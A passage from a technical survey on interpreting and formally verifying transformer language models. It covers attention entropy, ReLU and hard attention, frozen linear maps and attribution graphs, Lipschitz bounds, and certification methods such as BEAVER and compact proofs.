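Measured average entropies are much higher. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 2.013, using natural logarithms, for an unpruned language model. The effective support, a measure of how many tokens share the weight, was 11.4, and the first token alone received 42% of the attention. For LLaMA models, *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average entropy of 2.61 with the first token left out, and a substantially lower one with it included. The 2.61 falls to 2.27 when the entropy is computed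 from how much each remaining token contributes to a head's output, instead of from its weight alone. The output therefore depends on fewer tokens than the weights suggest, but still on more than one.

These averages can hide individual heads that are nearly hard. In the small language models of *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026), the most focused layers had entropies between about 1.0 and 1.4, and the most diffuse had entropies between 2.3 and 2.8. Early layers tended to be more diffuse, and attention spread out further as the models generated more text. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) reports that entropy patterns differ between heads and between contexts. So a head that looks nearly hard on one set of texts may not be on another, but a proof requires a gap for every allowed input.

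The first token gets a large share of the weight partly because softmax weights must add to one, so a head has to give weight to some token even when none is relevant. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this with a one-layer model on a synthetic task that contains a trigger token. At every position except the trigger's, the trained model put almost all its weight on the first position.

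Such heads are easy to approximate. In a model that generates text, the first position attends only to itself. If every prompt starts with the same marker token, its key and value in each layer are the same for every prompt, so a head that puts almost all its weight on that position has an almost constant output.

Hard attention is a poor match for heads that average very widely, because it would replace the average of hundreds of values with a single value. But these heads can be nearly linear in the values. If all N scores are within 0.01 of each other, every attention weight is within about 1% of 1/N, and the output is close to the plain average of the values. When the pruning study set the weights of whole heads to zero, those heads averaged in this way. At 70% pruning, the average entropy rose to about 3.5 and the effective support to roughly 51 tokens.

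Neither a single winning token nor a fixed average accurately describes heads that divide their weight unevenly among several tokens and shift it as the input varies. The averages above suggest that such heads are common, but we can't tell from entropy alone how much the weights would change within a given input region.

### ReLU attention

ReLU attention has finitely many pieces without any limit or approximation. It replaces the softmax weights with ReLU(sᵢⱼ), so the output at position i is

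Σⱼ ReLU(sᵢⱼ) vⱼ.

ReLU attention gives keys with negative scores a weight of exactly zero. If the keys and values are constants, it is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so all five properties hold. Each key contains the input weights of one neuron, and the corresponding value contains that neuron's output weights.

When everything varies, each score is quadratic in the input, and multiplying it by a value makes a cubic. In the single-number example, the output at the second position is

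x₁ · ReLU(x₁x₂) + x₂ · ReLU(x₂²).

Where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, this equals x₁²x₂ + x₂³. Elsewhere it equals x₂³. Lai and colleagues prove that ReLU attention always has this form and call it a cubic spline. In their usage, a spline is any continuous function made of finitely many polynomial pieces whose boundaries are also given by polynomials. (Ordinary cubic splines have smoother joins and usually flat boundaries.)

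Each attention layer can triple the degree of the polynomial on each piece, while ReLU feed-forward layers and residual connections add pieces without raising the degree. After t layers the degree can reach 3ᵗ, which is 9 after two layers, 59,049 after ten and about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ after 32. The polynomials that define the boundaries between pieces can have equally high degrees.

The formula for one piece quickly becomes too long to write out. An affine function of 100 variables has 101 coefficients, while a polynomial of degree 9 in the same variables, which two attention layers can produce, has up to about 4 trillion. A verifier would have to keep the formula in its layered form, with a variable for each intermediate value.

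ReLU attention also has more on/off choices than hard attention. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model that generates text, one head computes 500,500 scores. Each score can be positive or negative, so there are up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰⁶⁶⁵, sign patterns. Hard attention picks one of at most i keys at position i, so there are at most 1,000!, or about 10²⁵⁶⁸, patterns of selected keys.

The table compares the two variants on the five properties, for a single attention layer.

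| Form of attention | Finitely many cells | Polyhedral cells | Output on each cell | Exact cover | Cheap feasibility test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, keys and values fixed | yes | yes | constant | yes, with a rule for ties | yes |
| Hard, everything varies | yes | no, quadratic | affine | yes, with a rule for ties | no |
| ReLU, keys and values fixed | yes | yes | affine | yes | yes |
| ReLU, everything varies | yes | no, quadratic | cubic | yes | no |

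Lai and colleagues also ask which functions ReLU transformers can compute. Two heads can produce a product, because x · ReLU(y) − x · ReLU(−y) = xy. Further layers multiply these products, which gives any polynomial, and the feed-forward layers supply maxima. ReLU transformers can therefore compute every function that combines the inputs by addition, multiplication and maximum. If the Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture from 1956 is true, these functions are exactly the splines, but mathematicians have proved it only for functions of one or two variables. Even without the conjecture, ReLU transformers as a class are no simpler to verify than polynomials in general.

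Softmax attention need not be numerically close to ReLU attention, even though Lai and colleagues call it a "smoothed" cubic spline. In the earlier example, adding 1 to both scores, 2 and 4, leaves the softmax weights at 0.12 and 0.88 but changes the ReLU weights from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5. They say that softmax is a poor smooth substitute for ReLU and recommend softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), instead. Replacing softmax with ReLU in a trained model therefore produces a different model, and proofs about one carry over to the other only with a bound on the difference.

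### Accuracy after training

No such bound is necessary if ReLU attention performs well when models train with it from the start. The best evidence that it does comes from images. *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) trained small to large vision transformers on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs. With ReLU attention divided by the sequence length, accuracy approached or matched that of softmax as the models grew. The division was important, and it doesn't affect the degree of the pieces because the length is constant for a given input size. Removing the activation function reduced accuracy.

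However, these models normalised their queries and keys before computing the scores. Like RMSNorm, this step isn't polynomial, so the models were not cubic splines, and the accuracy result doesn't show that a purely piecewise polynomial transformer would do as well.

The evidence for language is weaker. Lai and colleagues cite the vision transformer work as support for ReLU attention in both language and vision, although that work's title and main comparison concern vision. According to *HSR-Enhanced Sparse Attention Acceleration* (2024), earlier researchers found that ReLU attention outperformed softmax in machine translation, particularly with a large memory of keys and values. In the attention-sink experiment, the ReLU version of the one-layer model reached comparable accuracy with almost no weight on the first position. This is consistent with the sink arising because softmax weights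 must add to one, but a one-layer model on a synthetic task is weak evidence about large language models.

Hard attention is harder to train because a small change to the query inside a cell doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent can't adjust the query. Sparse attention, which gives most keys a weight of exactly zero, is a compromise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps only the highest-scoring compressed entries in about half its layers, which shows that a large language model can work with such a restriction. But softmax still weights the remaining entries, so although the selection divides the input space into cells, the function on each cell is not a polynomial.

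Another version, sparsemax, uses the weights ReLU(sⱼ − t), with the threshold t chosen so that the weights add to one. Scores of 0.2 and 0.5 give a threshold of −0.15 and weights of 0.35 and 0.65, while scores of 2 and 4 give weights of 0 and 1. As long as the set of keys with positive weight stays the same, t is an affine function of their scores. Sparsemax attention is therefore also piecewise cubic, even though its weights add to one.

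Changing attention alone wouldn't make a current language model piecewise polynomial, because SwiGLU and RMSNorm would remain. SwiGLU could be replaced with ReGLU, which performed nearly as well in Shazeer's experiments, but each block would then multiply the degree by up to six, instead of three with a plain ReLU layer. RMSNorm would still add division and square roots, so the pieces wouldn't be polynomials, though exact verification would remain decidable.

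## Linear maps that are exact at one input

Hard attention and ReLU attention get finitely many pieces by replacing softmax, which changes the model. A frozen linear map leaves the model unchanged but describes it at only one input.

### Freezing a gate

In GELU(x) = x · Φ(x), the factor Φ(x) is 0.841 at x = 1. If we fix Φ(x) at that value and let only the factor x vary, we get the linear function 0.841x, which equals GELU exactly at x = 1. If we read Φ(x) as a soft gate, the gate now stays 84% open for every input. A frozen linear map applies the same step to a whole network by fixing every gate, attention weight and normalisation factor at its value for one input.

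At x = 1, the derivative of GELU is larger than Φ(1) = 0.841, because Φ(x) also rises with x. By the product rule, the derivative is Φ(x) + x · φ(x), which is 1.083 at x = 1, so the tangent there is 0.841 + 1.083(x − 1). For a network with many inputs and outputs, the derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian.

| x | GELU(x) | Frozen map | Error | Tangent | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.85219 | 0.84976 | 0.0024 | 0.85218 | 0.00001 |
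| 1.1 | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.950 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 1.683 | 0.27 | 1.925 | 0.030 |

When x moves from 1.1 to 1.01, its distance from 1 shrinks tenfold. The tangent's error shrinks about ninetyfold, but the frozen map's error shrinks only about tenfold, because its slope differs from the function's slope at 1.

In attention, the frozen map can even give the wrong direction for a change in the output. In the earlier single-number example, the tokens are 1 and 2, and the weights at the second position are 0.12 and 0.88. With these weights held constant, the output is 0.12x₁ + 0.88x₂, which rises with x₁ at a rate of 0.12. The true derivative with respect to x₁ is about −0.09, because raising x₁ also moves weight from the second token to the first, which has the smaller value. For example, raising x₁ to 1.1 lowers the output from 1.881 to 1.872.

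For an active ReLU without a bias, the frozen map and the derivative agree because the gate and the slope are both 1 until the neuron switches off. A ReLU network without biases therefore equals its Jacobian times the input everywhere in a cell. Biases add a constant to this formula but don't change the matrix.

For smooth components, the Jacobian times the input usually doesn't equal the output. For GELU at x = 1, the derivative times the input is 1.083, but the output is 0.841. RMSNorm is an extreme case. Its output hardly depends on the input vector's length, so the Jacobian times the input is almost zero, even at (3, 4), where the output is about (0.85, 1.13). Dividing the input by its root mean square, frozen at 3.54, gives the correct output.

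### Golden's experiments on language models

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) computed frozen linear maps for complete language models, choosing which terms to hold constant in each component.

| Component | Held constant | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| GELU or SiLU | the factor that multiplies z | z |
| SwiGLU | the whole gate, SiLU(W₁x) | W₂x |
| Attention | the softmax weights | the values |
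| RMSNorm | the divisor | the vector it divides |

The program computes every term as usual but "detaches" the ones in the middle column, treating them as constants when it takes derivatives. The resulting matrix, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, is the frozen linear map, and there is one for each input token. Multiplying each token's initial vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the final vector, from which the model computes the scores for the next token. The linear layers must have no biases, because biases would add a constant that the matrices leave out.

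Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B, and several others in an appendix. In 64-bit arithmetic, the matrices reproduced the final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The ordinary Jacobian's error was far larger. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic, and tests models up to a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For an eight-token prompt, computing the matrices of Llama 3.2 3B, each 3,072 by 3,072, took about ten seconds.

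The tiny error confirms only that the code is correct, because the same algebra would hold for a model with random weights. Any discovery about language models has to come from examining the matrices themselves.

Golden used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of terms. Each term maps one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value gives its size. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it equals 1 when only one term is nonzero. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

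He then looked for the tokens closest to the leading directions. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The output directions matched likely next tokens such as "most" and "first", and the input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated tokens. In Qwen 3 14B, the directions became readable at around layer 25. The match with likely next tokens is partly guaranteed, because a matrix with a stable rank near 1 sends almost every input in the same direction, and the matrices' outputs have to add up to the vector that produces the prediction.

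Golden also used the matrices to steer models. He computed one from the phrase "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer, applied it to the tokens of a new prompt and mixed the result into the model's own values at that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Similar interventions worked on a Llama and a Gemma model, but he presents all three as pilot results. The results suggest that the matrix carries the concept, but they don't show that it describes how the model handles the new prompt, since a matrix dominated by a few output directions would push almost any text towards the bridge.

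### Attribution graphs

A frozen map also makes contributions additive, which helps in tracing how a model reached its answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use this in *Circuit Tracing* to build attribution graphs, which show how parts of a prompt contribute to the next token through intermediate steps. They studied an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their employer, Anthropic.

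Ameisen and colleagues first train a replacement for the feed-forward layers. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any given token and often correspond to something recognisable, such as "the first letter is D". With this replacement, the 18-layer model kept the same most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. For each prompt they study, they therefore add the remaining errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

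With those terms frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. Suppose a feature on an earlier token has an activation of 3, the frozen attention weight is 0.5, and the trained matrices along the route multiply the signal by 0.8. The contribution is 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If everything else contributes −0.4, the receiving feature's input is 0.8. Each contribution becomes an edge in the graph. Even short prompts can have millions of edges, so the method prunes the graph. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

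For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main routes, one from each of the last three words. Each passes through features for a word's first letter and then through features that promote "DAG".

The local replacement model has activation paths in the original sense because its only remaining nonlinearity is JumpReLU, which passes a value through unchanged above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. All five properties of ReLU paths therefore hold for the replacement model, although its output can jump at cell boundaries. But the replacement model is guaranteed to match the language model on only one prompt.

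Ameisen and colleagues compare this replacement with a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and gets worse further away. The replacement can be worse than a Taylor approximation, which also matches the slope at that point, because freezing the attention weights can give a slope with the wrong sign. In tests that changed some features and measured the effect on others, the replacement predicted effects reasonably well a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

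### Explaining the attention weights

Freezing the attention weights leaves out why the model attended to one token and not another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended there because "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "essentially useless" when the main thing to explain is where the model attends.

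*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so if each is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. With 100 features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs, which the method ranks by the size of their contribution to the score. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the "Sally" token has a feature for names of aunts and uncles, which raises the score. When the researchers removed this feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

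They also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some heads attended more strongly when the colour matched the fruit and others when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

The method explains attention scores, but a token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores in the softmax. A token can receive most of the weight because something lowered the other scores, and Kamath and colleagues can find such effects only by manual inspection.

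Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for this competition. They split the inputs to a head into many small signals, estimate how much each one affects the attention weight, and remove the most influential first. After each removal they recompute the whole softmax, stopping when the weight falls below a threshold. They treat the removed signals as the explanation for the attention weight and trace each one back to earlier heads.

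The method was tested on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Alice". For Gemma-2 2B, the graphs had 87 components on average, compared with 688 for an earlier method that used a linear stand-in for softmax. In an automated test, 63% of the signals counted as interpretable in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test only checks whether a short description fits a signal's strongest examples better than it fits random text, so passing it is weak evidence that the description is right.

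Another approach keeps the weights frozen but also follows the scores backwards. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) divides the credit for a head's output equally among its queries, keys and values, then passes each share to the earlier components that produced them. A related score for how strongly one component affects another's inputs predicted how much damage removing a component would do, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 within a layer. But first-layer components received high credit on every prompt, whether or not the task was present, so a large contribution in a frozen graph doesn't show that a component matters for the task.

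Retraining a model so that it attends to fewer tokens also makes its graphs simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that a sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs than the ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. But freezing attention weights is still common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces computations in an image generator, treats them as constants and leaves their causes to future work.

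### Is a language model locally linear?

The title of Golden's earlier version calls language models locally linear. The argument relies on writing every component as a matrix A(x) times x, which is possible in transformers without biases, but the matrix isn't unique. For example, a SwiGLU neuron SiLU(a) · b with a = 1 and b = 2 outputs 1.462. Freezing the gate gives 0.731b, while freezing everything except the linear factor a inside SiLU gives 1.462a. Both are exact at this input, but if b rises by 0.1 and a stays the same, the first predicts an increase of 0.073 and the second predicts none.

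The next premise is that A(x*) times x* equals the output at the chosen input x*. This is also true, but a matrix with this property exists for any function f and any nonzero x*, however wildly f behaves nearby. One is

f(x*) x*ᵀ / |x*|²,

which sends x* to f(x*) by construction.

A linear map that matches the model exactly at x* therefore doesn't show that the model is linear near x*. The frozen map can have a different slope from the model at x*, and a transformer made of analytic components isn't affine on any region unless it is affine everywhere. The model is "locally linear" in the weaker sense that it has a tangent at x*, but so is every smooth function, and this doesn't tell us how far from x* the tangent stays accurate.

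In the later version, Golden uses the term "pointwise linear" and acknowledges that the matrix is very different at nearby inputs. He adds that this matters less for language models, since they only receive vectors that stand for real tokens. That is a fair defence if the aim is to explain one prediction, but a proof about many prompts would need new matrices for each of them. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁰ prompts of eight tokens.

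### How far a tangent can be trusted

Taylor's theorem gives the error of a tangent exactly. If f is a smooth function of one variable, then

f(x) − tangent(x) = f″(ξ)/2 · (x − x*)²

for some point ξ between x and x*. If |f″| is at most M within a distance r of x*, the error there is at most Mr²/2. To keep the error to at most e, it is enough to stay within

r = √(2e/M).

GELU's second derivative is never larger than 0.798 in size, so its tangent at any point is accurate to 0.01 within a distance of 0.158. Around x = 1, where GELU bends less, the distance is about 0.22. For an error of 0.0001, these distances shrink by a factor of about ten. Beyond them the tangent may still be accurate, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. (A verifier's linear bounds avoid this problem because it computes them for a whole range.)

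When a function has several inputs, r is the length of the change vector, and M must bound the second derivative in every direction. Llama 3.2 3B represents eight tokens with 24,576 numbers. If r is 0.158 and all the numbers change equally, each can change by only about 0.001.

### Slope and curvature of attention

To apply this formula to a transformer, we need a value of M for attention, but no single value works for all inputs to dot-product attention. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that dot-product attention doesn't even have a global Lipschitz constant, which would limit its slope everywhere.

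The proof considers a token equal to zero. Its query is zero, so all its scores are zero and its attention weights are equal, however large the other tokens are. A small change to the token then changes its scores in proportion to the size of the others. Suppose the tokens are the single numbers 0, a and −a, with Q, K and V all equal to 1. The slope of the first token's output with respect to that token is 1/3 + 2a²/3, which is 1 for a = 1 and about 6,667 for a = 100. For a = 100, moving the token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5. Since a can be arbitrarily large, the slope has no upper bound.

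A limit does exist if the tokens are bounded. Suppose the keys and values are fixed numbers yⱼ between −r and r, and only the query q varies, with weights proportional to exp(q · yⱼ). The slope of the weighted average of the yⱼ is their weighted variance, which is at most r². The second derivative is their third central moment, the weighted average of the cubed deviations from the mean, which is at most about 0.77r³ in size. The last column uses this bound as M.

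| Largest token size r | Limit on slope | Limit on curvature | Distance for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 100 | 770 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 770,000 | 0.00016 |

When all the tokens vary, the number of tokens also matters, because one token can affect the outputs at many positions. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known slope bounds for bounded inputs grow with the size of the input and the length of the sequence. A later bound improves on an earlier one by a factor of about √n for n tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that requiring bounded inputs is not very restrictive in practice, since a model has only finitely many possible inputs.

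RMSNorm also bounds the length of each input vector to attention, to √d when every gᵢ is 1. For d = 4,096 and 128-dimensional keys, the slope with respect to the query's token is then at most 4,096/√128, or about 362, times the norms of the trained matrices. RMSNorm and attention together therefore have a global Lipschitz constant for a fixed number of tokens. This constant can be very large because RMSNorm is steep near zero, where its slope is 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

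*On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) describes a version of attention that removes this problem by replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. Its slope has an upper bound that doesn't depend on how large the tokens are. A token is at distance zero from itself, which gives it the highest possible score, so very distant tokens get too little weight to move the output far. But current language models use dot products, so this bound doesn't apply to them.

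Depth shrinks the trusted distance further. If one layer computes f and the next computes g, the second derivative of the two together is

g″(f(x)) · f′(x)² + g′(f(x)) · f″(x).

Suppose every layer has a slope of at most 2 and a second derivative of at most 1. The bound on the network's second derivative is then 6 after two layers, 120 after four and about 9 × 10¹⁸ after 32. The tangent's error is guaranteed to stay within 0.01 up to a distance of 0.14 from the input after one layer, 0.013 after four and 5 × 10⁻¹¹ after 32. These figures assume the worst case in every layer. A trained model's tangent may be accurate much further out, but these bounds alone cannot prove it.

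## What can be proved about a language model

Linear bounds and tangents describe a model over a continuous range of vectors, but the input to a language model is text. Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so any limited set of changes to a prompt is a finite list of cases. If the list is short enough, a computer can run the model on all of them.

### Running every case

If a prompt has ten tokens and the vocabulary has 128,000, we can test every change to one token to check that none makes the model rank a forbidden token first. Each position has 127,999 alternatives, so there are about 1.28 million prompts to test, which takes about 21 minutes at 1,000 runs per second. The test needs no bounds on GELU or softmax. It also covers rounding errors, provided the tested program is the one in use and adds its numbers in a fixed order.

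With two changed tokens, there are 45 pairs of positions and 128,000² replacements for each pair, or about 7 × 10¹¹ prompts. At the same speed, testing them all would take 23 years, and testing every prompt with three changed tokens would take about 8 million years.

Enumeration stays practical for longer when fewer edits are allowed. A sentence of 60 letters has only 1,500 variants with one letter replaced. If each of ten words has five listed synonyms, the sentence has 6¹⁰ versions, about 60 million, which take 17 hours to check. With twenty such words, there are too many versions to check.

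### Balls around word vectors

Verifiers based on linear bounds usually check changes to a language model's embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token, rather than changes to the text. The verifier lets each embedding move anywhere within a distance ε of its original value and tries to prove that the output stays acceptable throughout this ball. Almost none of the points in the ball are embeddings of real tokens, so a proof covers many inputs that no text produces, and a failure inside the ball may not correspond to a failure on any text.

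The ball may also contain no other word's embedding. Liu and colleagues measure distance by summing the absolute differences between entries, and their standard models have 512 entries per vector. If a synonym's embedding differs from the original by 0.01 in every entry, it is 5.12 away, so a proof for a ball of radius 1 doesn't cover it. As they point out, a certified radius rules out synonym attacks within it, but to learn anything about text we also need to know which synonyms are that close.

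For a change to a single word, enumeration is often the better method. Liu and colleagues' optimised verifier took about 16 minutes on average to handle one word's vector in a six-layer model. At the speed assumed above, trying 128,000 replacements at one position would take 128 seconds and would check every replacement, however distant its embedding. Balls are more useful when many words change at once, because the time needed to compute linear bounds doesn't depend on the number of combinations. But the input region is also widest in that case, and the bounds are loosest.

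### Listed words in a single attention head

For one attention head, a list of words can be much easier to analyse than a continuous region. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studies the largest value that a chosen linear function of a head's output can take. Write hⱼ for the amount that token j's value vector contributes to this function. The result is then

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)hⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

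which exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

If the query is fixed, each term in this sum depends on only one token, so we can pick the best candidate for each position separately, without trying combinations. In the example below, one token is fixed and positions A and B have two candidates each.

| Token | Score s | Value h | Term at λ = 1.2 | Term at λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
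| Fixed | 0 | 0 | −1.20 | −1.40 |
| A, candidate 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A, candidate 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.22 | 0.74 |
| B, candidate 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| B, candidate 2 | −2 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.19 |

The best terms add up to about 0.85 at λ = 1.2 and −0.85 at λ = 1.4, so the maximum lies between 1.2 and 1.4. Narrowing the range further gives 1.300. Both positions use the candidate with the lower value, because A's gets more attention and B's takes less attention away from A.

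When the query also comes from a list, the method repeats this calculation for each candidate query. With ten positions and six candidates for each, it computes about 330 scores instead of checking 60 million combinations.

The problem is much harder if the query and a key vary within boxes, where each entry has its own range. Ataei proves that finding the maximum is then NP-hard even with two tokens. The proof encodes the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Ataei also proves that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the maximum to within 1/200 of the output's range, even when the score between the two tokens varies by no more than 2. The difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by a varying key. Softmax alone doesn't make the problem hard, because sorting the values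 solves it when the scores vary independently and the values are fixed.

The method for lists doesn't extend to a whole transformer. After the first block, each position's vector depends on several tokens, so the sum no longer splits into one term per token.

### The size of certified models

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) and the verifier DeepT (2021) established linear bounds as a way to verify transformers that classify text. Wei and colleagues explain that DeepT improved on the earlier method partly by using the fact that softmax weights add to one. The size of the models that can be verified has grown slowly since then. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still used the 2020 method as their state-of-the-art baseline. Their models have at most six layers, and none of them generates text.

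Work on larger models proves narrower claims. Ataei's certificates cover all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but only one head at a time. They account for how a token's attention score and value vary together, which bounding each operation separately does not. The error in the bound shrinks with the square of the input region's radius. On every head, the certificate was tighter than standard linear bounds, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But these experiments vary the normalised vectors that a head takes as input, and the certificates don't bound the full model's next-token predictions.

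*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves properties of one small circuit in a modified model the size of GPT-2. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) works on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters by considering one prompt at a time.

| Work | Model | What varies | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | up to 6 layers | one word's vector | the label of a review |
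| Ataei | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | the vectors that one head reads | that head's output |
| Somani | modified model of GPT-2's size | 1,280 listed prompts, plus small changes to the final vector | one circuit's choice between two quotation marks |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 4 to 70 billion parameters | the response to one prompt | the probability that the response passes a check |

For comparison, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and 7,168 numbers at each position. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers at each position, and the six-layer classifiers have 512.

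### All the responses to one prompt

BEAVER, a verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, runs the network instead of analyzing its nonlinear functions. The user supplies a prompt and an automatic check, such as a program that looks for private information or insecure code. BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. Each run of the model gives the exact probabilities of the next token after one partial response, and BEAVER multiplies the probabilities along a branch to get the probability of that sequence.

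Suppose the finished responses that pass the check have a total probability of 0.6, those that fail have 0.1, and the unresolved branches have 0.3. The probability of passing must then be between 0.6 and 0.9, and this interval can only shrink as the search continues. BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved branch, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order needs fewer runs to resolve every sequence above a given probability.

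Long responses are difficult because their probability is spread over so many sequences. If every token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of only about 0.00003, and resolving half the total probability would take nearly 19,000 such responses. This makes proving that a prompt is risky easier than proving that it is safe. If the user requires a 99% chance of passing, failed responses with a total probability just over 1% are enough to reject the prompt, but proving it safe requires successful responses with a total probability of 99%.

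Across three tasks and five models, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times more prompts as risky than a sampling-based verifier with the same budget. Wadhwa and colleagues also applied it to random samples of adversarial contexts. For every task and model, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts in the distribution were risky. This conclusion is statistical, so it does not establish whether any particular prompt outside the sample is risky. The results also depend on the check, since a classifier that misses a harmful response will count it as safe.

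Another kind of certificate concerns the training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) builds on a method that divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' votes. A malicious training example can then affect only one vote. If 35 models vote for one token and 15 for another, an attacker has to change at least 10 votes to produce a tie. The paper extends this idea from single tokens to phrases and conversations. The proof involves counting votes rather than analysing neurons, but it applies only to systems trained this way.

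### Compact proofs

All these methods treat a model as a collection of operations or as a black box. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues ask whether proofs about a model can be shorter when we understand the algorithm it has learned.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no feed-forward layer. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a model's exact accuracy can be found by running it on all of them. A compact proof must establish a lower bound on this accuracy with much less computation.

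The models learned a simple algorithm in which the head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 increases its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4 relative to the others. A number 5 below the maximum therefore gets about 1/480 of the maximum's weight.

The first reduction in the number of inputs to check comes from the same rearrangement that separated the tokens in Ataei's problem. Suppose the last number is q, the largest is m and the other two are a and b. If we ignore their order, the model prefers m to a particular wrong answer when a sum of four terms, one for each number, is positive. Replacing b with a second a gives one simpler case, and replacing a with a second b gives another. The original sum is the average of the sums in these two cases, so it is positive if both of them are. The proof therefore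 has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. It accounts for order by assuming the worst arrangement.

The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Further proofs avoid this cubic growth by grouping together the numbers well below the maximum, which receive little attention, and assuming that the head copies them in the most harmful way. Another version replaces the table of attention scores with a much simpler one that depends mainly on the size of the number being attended to. The figures below are averages over the 151 models.

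| Proof | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |

The accuracy a proof can guarantee also depends on how it combines worst cases. Suppose it must bound the sum of −y and y, where y can be 0 or 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the minimum of each term gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the part of a term that depends on the shared variable into the other term before they take the minimum. Without this step, the proof that groups the small numbers guarantees only 34.9% accuracy.

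They also found that bounds tended to be tighter in models whose attention scores matched the simplified description more closely. A poor description doesn't make the proof wrong. Interpretability work such as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* connects the tightness of the bound with the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof with the explanation's simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) explicitly requires the verifier to return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives.

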